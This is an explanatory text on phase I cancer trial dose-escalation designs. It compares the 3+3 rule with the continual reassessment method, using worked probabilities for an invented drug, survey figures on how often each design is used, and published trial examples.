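Investigators can measure the amount of drug in the blood from the first patient, even if no side effects have occurred. Simon and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Collins and colleagues to use this measurement to set the size of dose steps. Investigators first measure total exposure, the area under the curve of blood concentration over time, in mice at the LD10. That exposure becomes the target in people. If the first patients reach only a twentieth of the target, and exposure rises in proportion to dose, then the dose is about twentyfold too low to reach it and the trial can take large steps. The steps shrink as exposure approaches the target.

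This method addresses the main weakness of the Fibonacci scheme because it bases the size of each step on the estimated distance still to go. It works only if a given blood level does about the same harm in mice and people, and if the laboratory has a sensitive test for the active forms of the drug. Penel and Kramar add that collecting, shipping and analysing the samples may slow the trial down. They found that about 3 percent of trials used the method, while Le Tourneau and colleagues found that 1 percent did. *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)* describes a looser version, in which investigators started at a tenth of the mouse LD10 and planned modified Fibonacci steps but could change them in response to blood levels or results from a parallel British trial.

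### When large steps are dangerous

Large steps help most when the trial starts far below the MTD. They don't help with the invented drug, which starts at a fifth of its MTD: the modified Fibonacci scheme reaches 50 mg in three steps, and doubling takes three steps to pass it. Doubling also gives single patients 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg. If the DLT risk at 40 mg is about 24 percent, between the risks at the neighbouring doses, there is a 65 percent chance that none of the first three patients has a DLT (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.76). Unless two of them had moderate side effects, the fourth would then take 80 mg, with a DLT risk of about 52 percent.

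The harm from a large step also depends on how steep the curve is. On a common type of curve, multiplying the dose by r multiplies the odds of a DLT by r^b, where b is the steepness. If a dose has a 10 percent risk, doubling it raises the risk to 18 percent when b is 1 and to 64 percent when b is 4. With b at 4, a 33 percent step raises the risk to 26 percent. The invented drug's b is between about 1 and 2.

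Simon and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations. In 12 of the 20 fitted trials, designs 2 and 4 added at most one case of grade 4 toxicity per trial. In three trials with very steep curves, they added more than three cases. One was a trial of cyclopentenylcytosine, where less than one 40 percent step separated moderate toxicity from a DLT, so a double step could easily take patients from no warning signs to serious harm. In a trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the gap was more than four steps, so moderate side effects would probably have ended the fast phase in time.

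Dancey and colleagues consider large early steps suitable for drugs from a well-studied class, such as a new formulation of an old drug, if patients' blood levels are likely to be similar and doctors can monitor and treat the expected side effects. They advise smaller steps when animal studies suggest severe or irreversible organ damage, especially if toxicity rises steeply with dose, and larger cohorts when patients are likely to vary a lot. Unexplained animal deaths are another reason to avoid the fast designs. Much of this judgement has to rest on animal data, which often lead to a starting dose that is too high or too low.

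### Adding a dose during the trial

Large steps can also leave a gap around the MTD. If the invented drug started at 0.5 mg, doubling would eventually take the trial to 32 mg and then 64 mg, with DLT risks of about 19 and 41 percent. Neither is very close to the 30 percent target. The midpoint, 48 mg, has a risk of about 29 percent, but it isn't one of the trial's doses.

Investigators often solve this case by case. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial in Early‐Phase Oncology Combination* (George, Wadsworth and Mozgunov, 2026) proposes a formal rule for trials of two drugs together. After each cohort, a program calculates the probability of every possible boundary between combinations below the target and those above it. If one boundary is much more likely than the others, the existing combinations are probably all either clearly too weak or clearly too toxic. The trial then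 adds doses halfway between those on either side of the boundary. The method can't add doses outside the original range, and in the simulations it couldn't add any until the trial had treated 18 patients.

George and colleagues tested the rule in three scenarios where no starting combination had an acceptable DLT risk, defined as 16 to 33 percent. With one underlying design, the rule raised the chance of recommending an acceptable combination from zero to between 25 and 28 percent. Across all 12 scenarios, it exposed an average of 0.9 more patients per trial to toxic combinations. The rule made much less difference with a second design, which fitted a curve to the data, partly because the curve could not follow sharp jumps in toxicity.

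The team also reran a real trial of the cancer drugs neratinib and temsirolimus, using its results and simulated patients. With neratinib at 160 mg, none of six patients had a DLT on 50 mg of temsirolimus, but three of six did on 75 mg. After 30 patients in all, the rule added a temsirolimus dose of 62.5 mg and intermediate doses of neratinib.

Similar methods exist for single drugs, and many protocols already allow intermediate doses. George and colleagues recommend writing the method and the possible new doses into the protocol, so that the trial doesn't have to stop for an amendment. Even then, investigators must first treat enough people at the higher dose to be fairly sure it is too toxic. For the invented drug, several patients would receive 64 mg before anyone received 48 mg.

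## The 3+3 rule and why trials still use it

Once investigators have a list of doses, they need a rule for moving along it. In cancer trials this is usually the 3+3 rule, which needs no calculation and puts at most six patients on any dose. Norris and Triska (2024), in *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog*, turned the rule into a computer program. They started from a standard description, which comes down to this:

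1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If one of them has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. If all three avoid a DLT, go up. If any of them has one, the dose is too high.
4. If two or three of the first three patients have a DLT, the dose is too high.
5. Once a dose is too high, stop going up and recommend the dose below it as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

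In a more common version of the last step, investigators can recommend the lower dose only if six patients have taken it with at most one DLT. If only three have taken it, investigators give it to three more. If the six have two or more DLTs in total, this dose is also too high, and investigators repeat the check at the next lower dose. When even the lowest dose is too high, according to Hather and Mackey, some investigators close the trial and others try a fraction of the starting dose.

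In this short description, investigators raise the dose after one DLT in six patients, but Norris and Triska had to add that this applies only if no one has yet received the next higher dose.

### The chance of going up

Suppose the true DLT probability at a dose is p and patients' outcomes are independent. A trial can leave the dose upwards in two ways. Either none of the first three patients has a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)^3, or exactly one does and the next three all avoid one, which has probability 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3. Adding the two gives the chance of escalating:

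(1 − p)^3 × [1 + 3p(1 − p)^2]

When p is 0.30, this is 0.343 × 1.441, or 0.49, so a trial escalates about half the time from a dose with a 30 percent risk. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, uses the same example to argue that the rule does not make its target explicit.

Some investigators calculate the chance of escalating in advance. *Lenalidomide and dexamethasone in patients with relapsed multiple myeloma* reported a 91 percent chance if the true DLT rate was 10 percent, and 17 percent if it was 50 percent. The decision is harder when the true rate is between 20 and 33 percent, where most trials set their targets. Across that range, the chance of escalating falls from 71 to 43 percent.

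For the invented drug, multiplying the chances of escalating gives the probability that a trial reaches each dose. The last two columns show how often the trial recommends each dose, first under the simple version of the rule and then under the version that requires six patients.

| Dose (mg) | True DLT probability | Chance of escalating | Trial gets this far | Recommended (simple) | Recommended (six patients) |
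|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 100% | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 97% | 26% | 28% |
| 33 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 88% | 32% | 33% |
| 50 (MTD) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 63% | 24% | 22% |
| 70 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 31% | 7% | 5% |
| 93 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 7% | 1% | under 1% |

In the remaining 3 percent of trials, even 10 mg appears too toxic. About 37 percent of trials never reach the true MTD, and about 31 percent go past it. Fewer than a quarter recommend the MTD, and the most likely recommendation is 33 mg, one level too low.

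Investigators can recommend 50 mg only after finding 70 mg too toxic. So whenever they correctly recommend 50 mg, at least three patients have already received an excessive dose, and at least two of them have had a DLT.

### The same nine patients

In the common data set, one of the three patients at 33 mg had a DLT, so under the 3+3 rule the next three also receive 33 mg. If none of them has a DLT, which happens 51 percent of the time (0.80^3), the trial moves to 50 mg. Otherwise it rejects 33 mg, although the true risk there is only 20 percent, and can no longer reach the MTD. Before those three are treated, the trial has an 18 or 19 percent chance of eventually recommending 50 mg, depending on the version of the rule.

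If one of the three new patients has a DLT, the total at 33 mg is two in six, or 33 percent. That is the closest observed rate to the 30 percent target that six patients can give, but under the rule it means the dose is too high.

The rule ignores results at lower doses, so the decision would be the same if the trial had treated six patients at each lower dose and one in each group had had a DLT. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinicians often take results at lower doses into account informally. However, the trial never returns to a rejected dose, so one unlucky cohort can decide the outcome.

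Each additional dose below the MTD is another point at which the trial can stop too soon. If the invented trial began with five extra doses, each with a 5 percent risk, its chance of reaching 50 mg would fall from 63 to 55 percent. Starting very low and taking small steps therefore makes a 3+3 trial slower and more likely to stop too soon.

### The target nobody chose

Clinical investigators generally believe that the 3+3 rule finds a dose with a DLT rate between 17 and 33 percent, or one to two patients in six. Hather and Mackey found some mathematical support for this. They took the observed DLT rates at the end of a trial and adjusted them so that they never fell as the dose rose. They then looked for the highest dose whose adjusted rate did not exceed a chosen target. For any target of at least one-sixth but less than one-third, this method gives the same answer as the six-patient version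 of the rule. An investigator who wants 18 percent would therefore get the same recommendation from the same data as one who wants 32 percent.

The true risk at the dose the 3+3 rule recommends depends on how risk rises with dose. Hather and Mackey cite one estimate of 23 to 28 percent, from 22 real trials, and another of 19 to 29 percent, from three theoretical dose-risk curves. For the invented drug, the risk averages about 20 percent across the trials that recommend a dose. So the rule is, on average, too cautious for investigators who would accept a 30 percent risk.

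Under the 3+3 rule, the decision to go up depends only on what happened at the present dose and involves no estimate of the risk at the next one. If the invented drug's list jumped from 33 mg to 93 mg, three patients without a DLT at 33 mg would be enough to send the next three to a dose with a 60 percent risk. The rule does limit the number of people harmed at any one dose. Norris and Triska note that a correctly run trial can record at most four DLTs at a single level (one in the first cohort and three in the second).

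Hather and Mackey also calculated the worst case for the final recommendation. Suppose doses are harmless up to some point and every dose after that has a DLT probability of v. Let e be the chance of escalating from a dose with risk v, and let f be the chance that such a dose causes no DLTs in its first three patients but at least two in the next three. The trial may reject the first dangerous dose at once, with probability 1 − e. It may also pass that dose, reject the one above, come back down and reject it then. Because every dangerous dose has the same risk, the chance Q of eventually rejecting it satisfies

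Q = (1 − e) + f × Q, so Q = (1 − e) / (1 − f)

The chance of recommending a dangerous dose is 1 − Q, which is 57 percent when v is 0.25, 45 percent when v is 0.30 and 18 percent when v is 0.45. Real curves usually give lower figures. For the invented drug, the same version of the rule has about a 5 percent chance of recommending a dose with a risk of 45 percent or more.

A liver cancer trial described in *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* ran into this problem. Its investigators used the 3+3 rule without stating a target. None of their 12 patients had a DLT at any of the three doses, so they declared the highest dose, 0.75 mg per kilogram, to be the MTD and planned to give it to 31 more people. After two of these patients developed life-threatening falls in their platelet counts, the investigators lowered the MTD to 0.60. By then, sixteen patients had started at the higher dose, and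 only four more started at the new one.

### How often trials use it

Surveys of trial designs go back to the early 1990s. Love and colleagues cite figures for the oldest trials in the table below, and *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* collects several later counts. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* covers 58 cancer protocols, and *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* covers trials published from 2020 to 2022.

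| Trials | 3+3 rule | Model-based or model-assisted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 1991–2006 | – | 1.6% (model-based) | Love and colleagues |
| Targeted drugs, 2000–2010 | 49% | 8% (model-based) | *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs* |
| Drug combinations, 2011–2013 | 88% (including modified forms) | – | *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs* |
| Published 2012–2014 | – | 6.4% (model-based) | Love and colleagues |
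| Cancer protocols, 2017–2023 | 72% (all rule-based designs) | 19% | *Assessing the reporting quality* |
| Published 2020–2022 | 74% | 11% | *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* |
| Industry protocols, 2021–2024 | 40% | 32% (BOIN alone) | *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs* |

In the most recent survey, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), a model-assisted design, was used almost as often as the 3+3 rule. According to *Vivek Subbiah*, an OncoDaily post by a co-author of that survey, the share of trials with Bayesian designs rose from 48 percent to 75 percent between 2021 and 2024. If that is right, at most a quarter of the latest protocols used the 3+3 rule.

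Part of the drop from 74 to 40 percent comes from the choice of trials. The last survey covered only industry protocols, and companies often have more statisticians than universities. Protocols also show which designs investigators are choosing now, whereas a trial published in 2021 may have been designed years earlier. Even so, use of the rule does seem to be falling quickly in industry, after decades in which statisticians' objections had little effect.

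### Why it lasted

The obvious explanation is that the rule is simple, which Jaki and colleagues thought might be reason enough. It is easier to use than designs that require someone to fit a curve after every cohort, but BOIN's decision table is almost as easy. The recent surveys fit this explanation fairly well, since the design that spread fastest was one that statisticians had made simple.

Around 2015, Love and colleagues sent a questionnaire about other obstacles to 200 clinicians and researchers and received 79 replies. The most common obstacle was lack of training (57 percent), followed by lead investigators' preference for designs such as 3+3 (53 percent) and a shortage of resources for design work before a trial has funding (50 percent). Many respondents had signed up for a workshop on dose finding, so other clinicians and researchers probably had less training.

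Lack of time seems to have been a greater obstacle than lack of software. A model-based design needs repeated discussion between doctors and statisticians, often before a grant deadline and before anyone is paying for the work. Free programs already existed, and 83 percent of the lead investigators who replied had access to a statistician who could help with a more complex design, though only 53 percent of the statisticians had specialised software.

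More than 20 percent of respondents believed, largely mistakenly, that regulators preferred the 3+3 rule. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* lists British, European and American guidance, some from as early as 2006, that recommends considering alternatives. Ethics committees may be less open to alternatives. *Characteristics of Early Phase Clinical Trials for Rare Cancers* reports that an unfamiliar design can make a protocol harder to get approved. Official endorsement may still help a new design spread. The US Food and Drug Administration formally endorsed BOIN for finding the MTD in 2021, shortly before its use rose, but easy-to-use software was also available, so it is hard to say how much the endorsement mattered.

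In January 2026, the agency issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods more generally. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, describes phase I as the most successful use of these methods so far, but notes that simple rules are still common there.

Many doctors also distrust models. Love and colleagues found that they tend to see a model-based design as a black box and worry that they won't be allowed to overrule it, although the model's dose is only a guideline. Some had better grounds for doubt, since 16% of respondents reported a bad experience with an alternative design. The most common written comment was that a model-based trial had been slower or larger than a typical 3+3 trial. Love and colleagues reply that the benefit lies in a more accurate dose, which may save money in phases II and III. That is reasonable, but the phase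 I team has to run the slower or larger trial, and somebody else may get the benefit.

### The case for and against

The best defence of the 3+3 rule is that everyone can know in advance exactly what it will do. For a trial with two doses, Norris and Triska's program lists all 46 possible paths, and anyone can check them against the written rule. The program can also prove safety properties before the first patient arrives. The rule assumes no dose-toxicity curve, so a wrong one can't mislead the trial. It also needs few patients. For the invented drug, its six-patient version would treat about 17 people on average, and about three of them would have a DLT.

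Hather and Mackey, one of whom worked for the drug company Genentech, argued that the rule had served drug development relatively well even though it had no defined target. They thought statisticians often compared newer designs with an unrealistic version of the rule in which every dose was fixed in advance. Investigators also often treat another 12 to 18 patients at the recommended dose before phase II, which provides a second test of a dose that looked safe in six patients.

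The extra patients in that second test may reveal that a dose is too high, as they did in the liver cancer trial, but only after some of them have been harmed. If the dose is too low, they will tolerate it well and give nobody a reason to raise it. For the invented drug, the rule recommends a dose that is too low about ten times as often as one that is too high, so the extra patients would mostly guard against the less common mistake.

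*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that the 3+3 rule is sub-optimal. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, which many investigators don't find convincing. A little evidence also comes from real trials. *A new pragmatic design* cites a comparison of 172 trials in which the model-based ones were shorter, needed fewer patients and had a lower percentage of DLTs. But only 11 of the trials were model-based, and their investigators may have chosen that approach for drugs that were easier to test.

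*Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?* (2021) re-analysed the toxicity data from 22 published 3+3 trials using BOIN and the continual reassessment method, the best-known model-based design, with target DLT rates of 25 and 30 percent. The newer designs chose a higher dose than the published MTD in about 40 percent of the trials. Some of that difference was inevitable, because the 3+3 rule tends to settle on a dose with a DLT rate below 30 percent. The original data also cannot prove that patients would have done better on the higher doses.

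The choice of design also matters less when a drug causes few severe side effects. About half of the trials in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* never reached an MTD, and if no patient has a DLT, almost any design will reach the highest planned dose. The 3+3 rule is most harmful when a drug is toxic and its patients would accept a fairly high risk, because later patients may receive a lower dose than they could have tolerated.

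## Escalating by a fitted curve

Under the 3+3 rule, the next decision doesn't depend on the six patients who took 10 and 20 mg of the invented drug, whereas the continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all nine results. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the CRM in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that in a phase I trial the dose-toxicity curve has to be roughly right only near the target, and that as many patients as possible should receive the dose that currently looks best. Jaki and colleagues explain that the name refers to the repeated analysis of all the data gathered so far.

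### From skeleton to dose

Before the trial, the investigators guess the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at each dose. These guesses are called the skeleton. For the invented drug, they choose 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, which happen to match the true curve exactly. Real guesses are seldom this accurate, and a poor skeleton can lead to the wrong dose.

A model with one unknown number, a, turns the skeleton into a family of curves. If s_i is the guess for dose i, the modelled DLT probability is

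p_i = s_i^a

When a is 1, the curve is the skeleton. A larger a lowers the risk at every dose, and a smaller one raises it. At 50 mg, for example, the risk is 9 percent when a is 2 and 55 percent when a is 0.5. Changing a never changes the order of the doses by risk.

A one-parameter model suits these trials because most patients end up at a single dose as the trial goes on, and results at one dose can be used to estimate only one number. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, also report that in the original simulations the one-parameter model did better than a two-parameter model in trials of up to about 25 patients, even when the two-parameter model had generated the data.

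The investigators also need a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what they believe about a before the trial. The 1990 version used an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A common later choice is a normal distribution for log a, centred on zero. With a variance of 1.34, this prior is vague, giving a 95 percent chance that the risk at 50 mg is between almost zero and 88 percent. *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* uses an even vaguer prior, with a variance of 4.

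After each cohort, a program multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for each value of a, and rescales the product to get the posterior distribution. It then averages each p_i over the posterior to estimate the risk at every dose, and the next cohort receives the dose whose estimate is closest to the target. The original version put the average value of a into the curve instead, mainly to save computing time. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* also describes a more cautious rule, which chooses the dose whose estimate is closest to the target without exceeding it.

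In the original proposal, the trial ended after 20 to 25 patients, and the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) was the dose that the next patient would have received. Other trials stop once more patients seem unlikely to change the answer. The rViscumin trial was to end when there was more than a 90 percent chance that the next five patients would all get the same dose. O'Quigley and Conaway note that under broad conditions the method is sure to settle on a dose with a risk near that of the MTD, but that dose may not be the MTD itself.

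### Fitting the curve to nine patients

In the common data set, none of three patients had a DLT at 10 mg, none of three at 20 mg and one of three at 33 mg. Leaving out a constant, the likelihood is

(1 − 0.05^a)^3 × (1 − 0.10^a)^3 × 0.20^a × (1 − 0.20^a)^2

The first two terms increase with a, and a larger a means a safer drug. The DLT at 33 mg contributes the term 0.20^a, which decreases with a. The likelihood peaks at about a = 1.10. One can use this maximum-likelihood estimate, which needs no prior, or combine the likelihood with the normal prior and average over the resulting posterior.

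| Dose (mg) | Skeleton | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 33 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 70 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 93 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

On either calculation, the estimated risk at 50 mg is closest to the target of 0.30, so the next three patients receive 50 mg. The 3+3 rule would give them 33 mg. The risk at 50 mg is still very uncertain. Under the posterior distribution, it has a 95 percent probability of being between about 5 and nearly 60 percent.

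Investigators can work out in advance what they would do after each possible result. *How to design a dose-finding study* calls these sequences dose transition pathways and recommends checking them for bad behaviour before the trial opens. For the next cohort at 50 mg, maximum likelihood gives these:

| DLTs in three patients at 50 mg | Chance on the true curve | New estimate at 50 mg | Next dose |
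|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 18% | 70 mg |
| 1 | 44% | 29% | 50 mg |
| 2 | 19% | 37% | 33 mg |
| 3 | 3% | 46% | 33 mg |

So the trial has about a one in three chance of going past the MTD at its next step. It may also drop back to 33 mg after an unlucky cohort, but unlike a 3+3 trial it can return to 50 mg later.

### Borrowing strength across doses

Statisticians call it "borrowing strength" when results from one dose are used to estimate the risk at another. If the trial had only the three patients at 33 mg, the best-fitting curve would match the observed rate of 33 percent there and predict 44 percent at 50 mg, so the next cohort would stay at 33 mg. Including the six DLT-free patients at lower doses reduces the estimate at 33 mg from 33 to 17 percent, so the trial escalates.

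DLTs at low doses have the opposite effect. One DLT in six patients at each of the two lower doses would not affect the 3+3 rule's decision, but the CRM would estimate a DLT risk of 33 percent at 33 mg and 44 percent at 50 mg, so the trial would not escalate.

O'Quigley and Conaway give a 16-patient example with six dose levels and a target DLT risk of 20 percent. None of the first six patients, treated at the two lowest levels, had a DLT, but two of the next three did at level 3. The fitted curve then put the risk at 15 percent at level 2 and 32 percent at level 3, so the tenth patient received level 2, as did the remaining six. The final estimate at level 2 was 21 percent, compared with a true risk of 22 percent, although the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 7 to 39 percent.

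When the investigators decide to escalate to 50 mg, no patient has taken that dose, so the estimate of 27 percent is an extrapolation along the assumed curve.

### The early overshoot

In the original method, the first patient took the dose whose skeleton value was closest to the target, with no requirement to start low. Patients were treated one at a time, and the dose could jump several levels from one to the next. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher's reason was ethical. They held that seriously ill patients, including the first, should get the best available guess at a useful dose.

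For the invented drug, the first patient would take 50 mg. With the normal prior, the second would take 70 mg if the first had no DLT, and the third would take 93 mg if the second also had none. On the true curve, the first two patients would both avoid a DLT 38.5 percent of the time (0.70 × 0.55). The third patient would then face a 60 percent risk of a DLT at a dose chosen from the results of two patients.

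Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994), in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs*, reported from simulations that the CRM would treat more patients at very high doses than the standard design and would also take longer. Rubinstein and Simon, two of the CRM's critics, later wrote that patients were more likely to receive doses above the MTD with the CRM, sometimes by two or more levels, and that side effects at those doses could be both more frequent and more serious. They blamed the practice of treating every patient at the current best estimate of the MTD, because early estimates are mostly guesswork. In one published version of the model, a dose with an expected DLT rate of 20 percent had a 33 percent chance of a true rate above 75 percent.

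O'Quigley rejected both findings in *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999), arguing that Korn and colleagues had simulated only a modified version of the CRM. On the same three dose-toxicity curves, the CRM as its inventors defined it was both quicker and safer than the standard design.

Both sides were defending their own work, and the results depend on how the model is set up. Averages over simulated trials also answer only part of the criticism, because a method can do well on average and still recommend a reckless step in a particular trial. This happened in a leukaemia trial of homoharringtonine, which had five doses from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre a day and a target DLT rate of 33 percent. After three patients took the lowest dose without a DLT, the model recommended the highest, a twelvefold increase. The investigators refused and gave 3 mg.

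Their caution was probably right. At the end of the trial, the fitted curve gave a 53 percent risk at 6 mg, although no patient had taken that dose. The trial also gives some support to O'Quigley's side. One of the three patients at 3 mg had a DLT, as happened at 33 mg in the invented trial, and the next cohort moved up to 5 mg, which became the recommended dose. According to *How to design a dose-finding study*, a 3+3 trial would have treated nine patients below that dose, while this one treated six.

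### Starting low and climbing one level at a time

In 1995, Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi suggested starting at the usual low dose, going up at most one level at a time and treating patients in cohorts. Rubinstein and Simon report that in the team's simulations these changes removed the extra DLT risk and kept most of the gain in accuracy and efficiency.

If the invented trial starts at 10 mg and observes each cohort for four weeks, it needs nine patients and 12 weeks before anyone takes 50 mg. Some investigators compromise, as in the Viola trial of two leukaemia drugs, where the team thought the fourth of seven doses most likely to be the MTD and started at the third.

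The ban on skipping seems to have very little downside. Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008), in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3*, ran the original method with and without it and found that the overall results did not change. The ban can still matter in a single trial. Suppose the invented trial treated three more patients at 33 mg and none had a DLT. The maximum-likelihood estimates would be 20 percent at 50 mg and 35 percent at 70 mg, so 70 mg would be closest to the target, but the ban would limit the next cohort to 50 mg. If 70 mg were the right dose, the trial would reach it one cohort and four weeks later, but its true risk of 45 percent is too high.

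The protection the ban gives depends on how far apart the doses are. Rubinstein and Simon complain that Goodman and colleagues gave no guidance on choosing the spacing.

### Cohorts and two-stage designs

When patients are treated in cohorts of two or three, one lucky patient's result can't raise the dose on its own. But the curve then gets fewer updates, and *How to design a dose-finding study* says that a cohort size of one gives better statistical performance. Cohorts do save a lot of time. With four weeks of observation, 20 patients treated one at a time take 80 weeks, whereas seven cohorts of up to three take 28. Waiting for each patient may partly explain why Korn and colleagues found CRM trials so slow.

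A two-stage design avoids some of the drawbacks of starting low. In the first stage, investigators raise the dose by simple rules, often with one patient at each level, and start fitting the curve only after the first DLT. Møller introduced this idea to the CRM in 1995, building on earlier work by Storer. Designs that use maximum likelihood without a prior need such a stage because, until a patient has a DLT, the likelihood keeps rising as the parameter a grows, and the estimated risk falls to zero at every dose.

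The rViscumin trial shows how a first stage can reduce the number of patients treated at low doses. It went from 10 to 3,200 nanograms per kilogram with only ten patients, one at each dose, though if one had had a moderate side effect, two more would have been treated at the same dose. The investigators chose a skeleton only after the first DLT, and from then on they fitted the curve after every patient. The whole trial treated 37 people, while a 3+3 trial would have treated at least 36 at doses below the recommended one.

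Testing each dose on a single patient gives less protection during escalation, though. If the invented trial treated one patient at each dose, it would have a 68 percent chance of reaching 50 mg without a DLT (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). It would then have only three results to use, compared with nine in the cohort version.

Iasonos and colleagues compared several of these versions in simulated trials with a target of 25 percent. The table shows their results averaged over five scenarios in which the highest dose was the MTD.

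| Version of the CRM | Trials that found the MTD | Patients treated at the MTD |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at the best guess, no skipping | 61% | 46% |
| Two-stage, one patient per dose at first, no skipping | 63% | 42% |
| Two-stage, one or two patients per dose at first | 62% | 35% |
| Starts at the lowest dose, cohorts of three | 63% | 18% |

The repairs made almost no difference to accuracy, but they greatly reduced the share of patients who received the right dose. A slow start does badly in these scenarios, because a trial with eight doses and cohorts of three treats 21 people before it reaches the top dose. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the first three versions had exactly 20 patients, while the version with cohorts of three had at least 18 and could go on for longer.

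The results of Iasonos and colleagues partly support the early critics' concerns about safety. The 3+3 rule caused fewer DLTs than the version that starts at the best guess, but about as many as the two-stage and cohort versions. A design that treats more patients near a 25 percent target will cause more DLTs than one that keeps them well below it, so a higher count does not by itself show that a design is unsafe.

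### No step up straight after a DLT

Most doctors would hesitate to raise the dose just after a patient has had a DLT. In 1994, Faries formally restricted the CRM from doing this. Cheung (2005), in *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies*, named the principle coherence. An increase is coherent only if the previous patient showed no sign of toxicity, and a decrease is coherent only if the previous patient did.

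According to Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, the basic Bayesian method follows this principle without an explicit rule. If patients arrive one at a time, a DLT raises the estimated risk at every dose, so the dose with estimated risk closest to the target can only stay the same or fall. Adding the rule would therefore not change which doses are chosen. But *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that ad hoc changes to the method can make it violate the principle.

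The invented trial shows how two sensible safeguards can conflict. After six patients at 10 and 20 mg had no DLTs, the posterior mean DLT probabilities were 24 percent at 70 mg and 36 percent at 93 mg, about equally close to the target. The ban on skipping doses allowed only 33 mg. When one patient at that dose had a DLT, the best estimate of the MTD fell to 50 mg, which was still a step above 33 mg.

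Cheung's version of the principle for cohorts forbids a dose increase when the share of patients with a DLT in the latest cohort is at or above the target. Here the share is one in three, or 33 percent, and the target is 30 percent, so a trial with this rule would stay at 33 mg, as it would under the 3+3 rule. With a target of 35 percent, the rule would have allowed the move to 50 mg.

Under the rule, the invented trial can go up only after a cohort with no DLTs, which happens 51 percent of the time at 33 mg. Each failure adds another three patients and four weeks, but it doesn't end the escalation, as it would under the 3+3 rule. If one of the next three patients had a DLT, making two in six, the estimates would be 22 percent at 33 mg and 32 percent at 50 mg. The trial would stay at 33 mg for another cohort and could still reach the MTD later.

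### Safety stops

The basic method always selects a dose, even if every dose is too toxic. Investigators therefore add a rule for closing the trial, typically when there is at least a 90 percent probability that the risk at the lowest dose exceeds the target. Even a high rate of DLTs among the first few patients may not meet this threshold. If two of the first three patients had a DLT at 10 mg of the invented drug, the probability (with the normal prior) would be about 79 percent, and the trial would continue at 10 mg.

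The doctors have to judge whether that is acceptable, and a team can adjust the threshold until the answer looks right to them. The Viola investigators did this by deciding how many DLTs at the lowest dose would make them want to stop. The statisticians then found a rule to match: stop if there is more than a 72 percent chance that the DLT risk at that dose is at least 10 percentage points above the target. A stricter rule protects patients sooner but makes the team more likely to abandon a usable drug after a run of bad luck.

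Other designs apply a similar test at every dose. In *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025), if the chosen dose fails the test, the next cohort gets the highest dose that passes, and the trial ends if none does. The design still bans skipping doses and incoherent increases. These rules do not directly limit the chance that the next dose is above the MTD. That chance is about 50% when the estimate equals the target, and some later designs cap it.

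## What happens when the fitted curve is wrong

The continual reassessment method (CRM) adjusts a single number, *a*, so if the skeleton has the wrong shape, no value of *a* will make the whole curve right. The method can still find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) if the curve is about right near the target. But no data can correct the curve above the highest dose that patients have taken.

### When a wrong curve finds the right dose

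The 16-patient example from O'Quigley and Conaway had a target of 20 percent and a poor skeleton. The table compares the skeleton with the true risks and with the fitted curve at the end of the trial.

| Dose level | Skeleton | True DLT probability | Final fitted curve | Choice if all data came from this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Level 3 |
| 2 (MTD) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | Level 2 |
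| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.39 | Level 1 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Level 1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Level 1 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 | Level 1 |

The final curve overstates the risk at level 1 fivefold and understates it from level 3 upwards. It is almost exactly right at level 2, because 10 of the 16 patients took that dose.

The last column shows what would happen with unlimited data from one level and none from the others. The curve would then match the true risk R_i at that level, which fixes a at

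a_i = log R_i / log s_i

where s_i is the skeleton value. In 1996 Shen and O'Quigley proved that the CRM eventually settles on the MTD if every one of these a_i leads the model to choose the MTD. Their proof also assumes that the true risk rises with dose, that the modelled risk does too, and that changing a moves the modelled risk smoothly in one direction at every dose.

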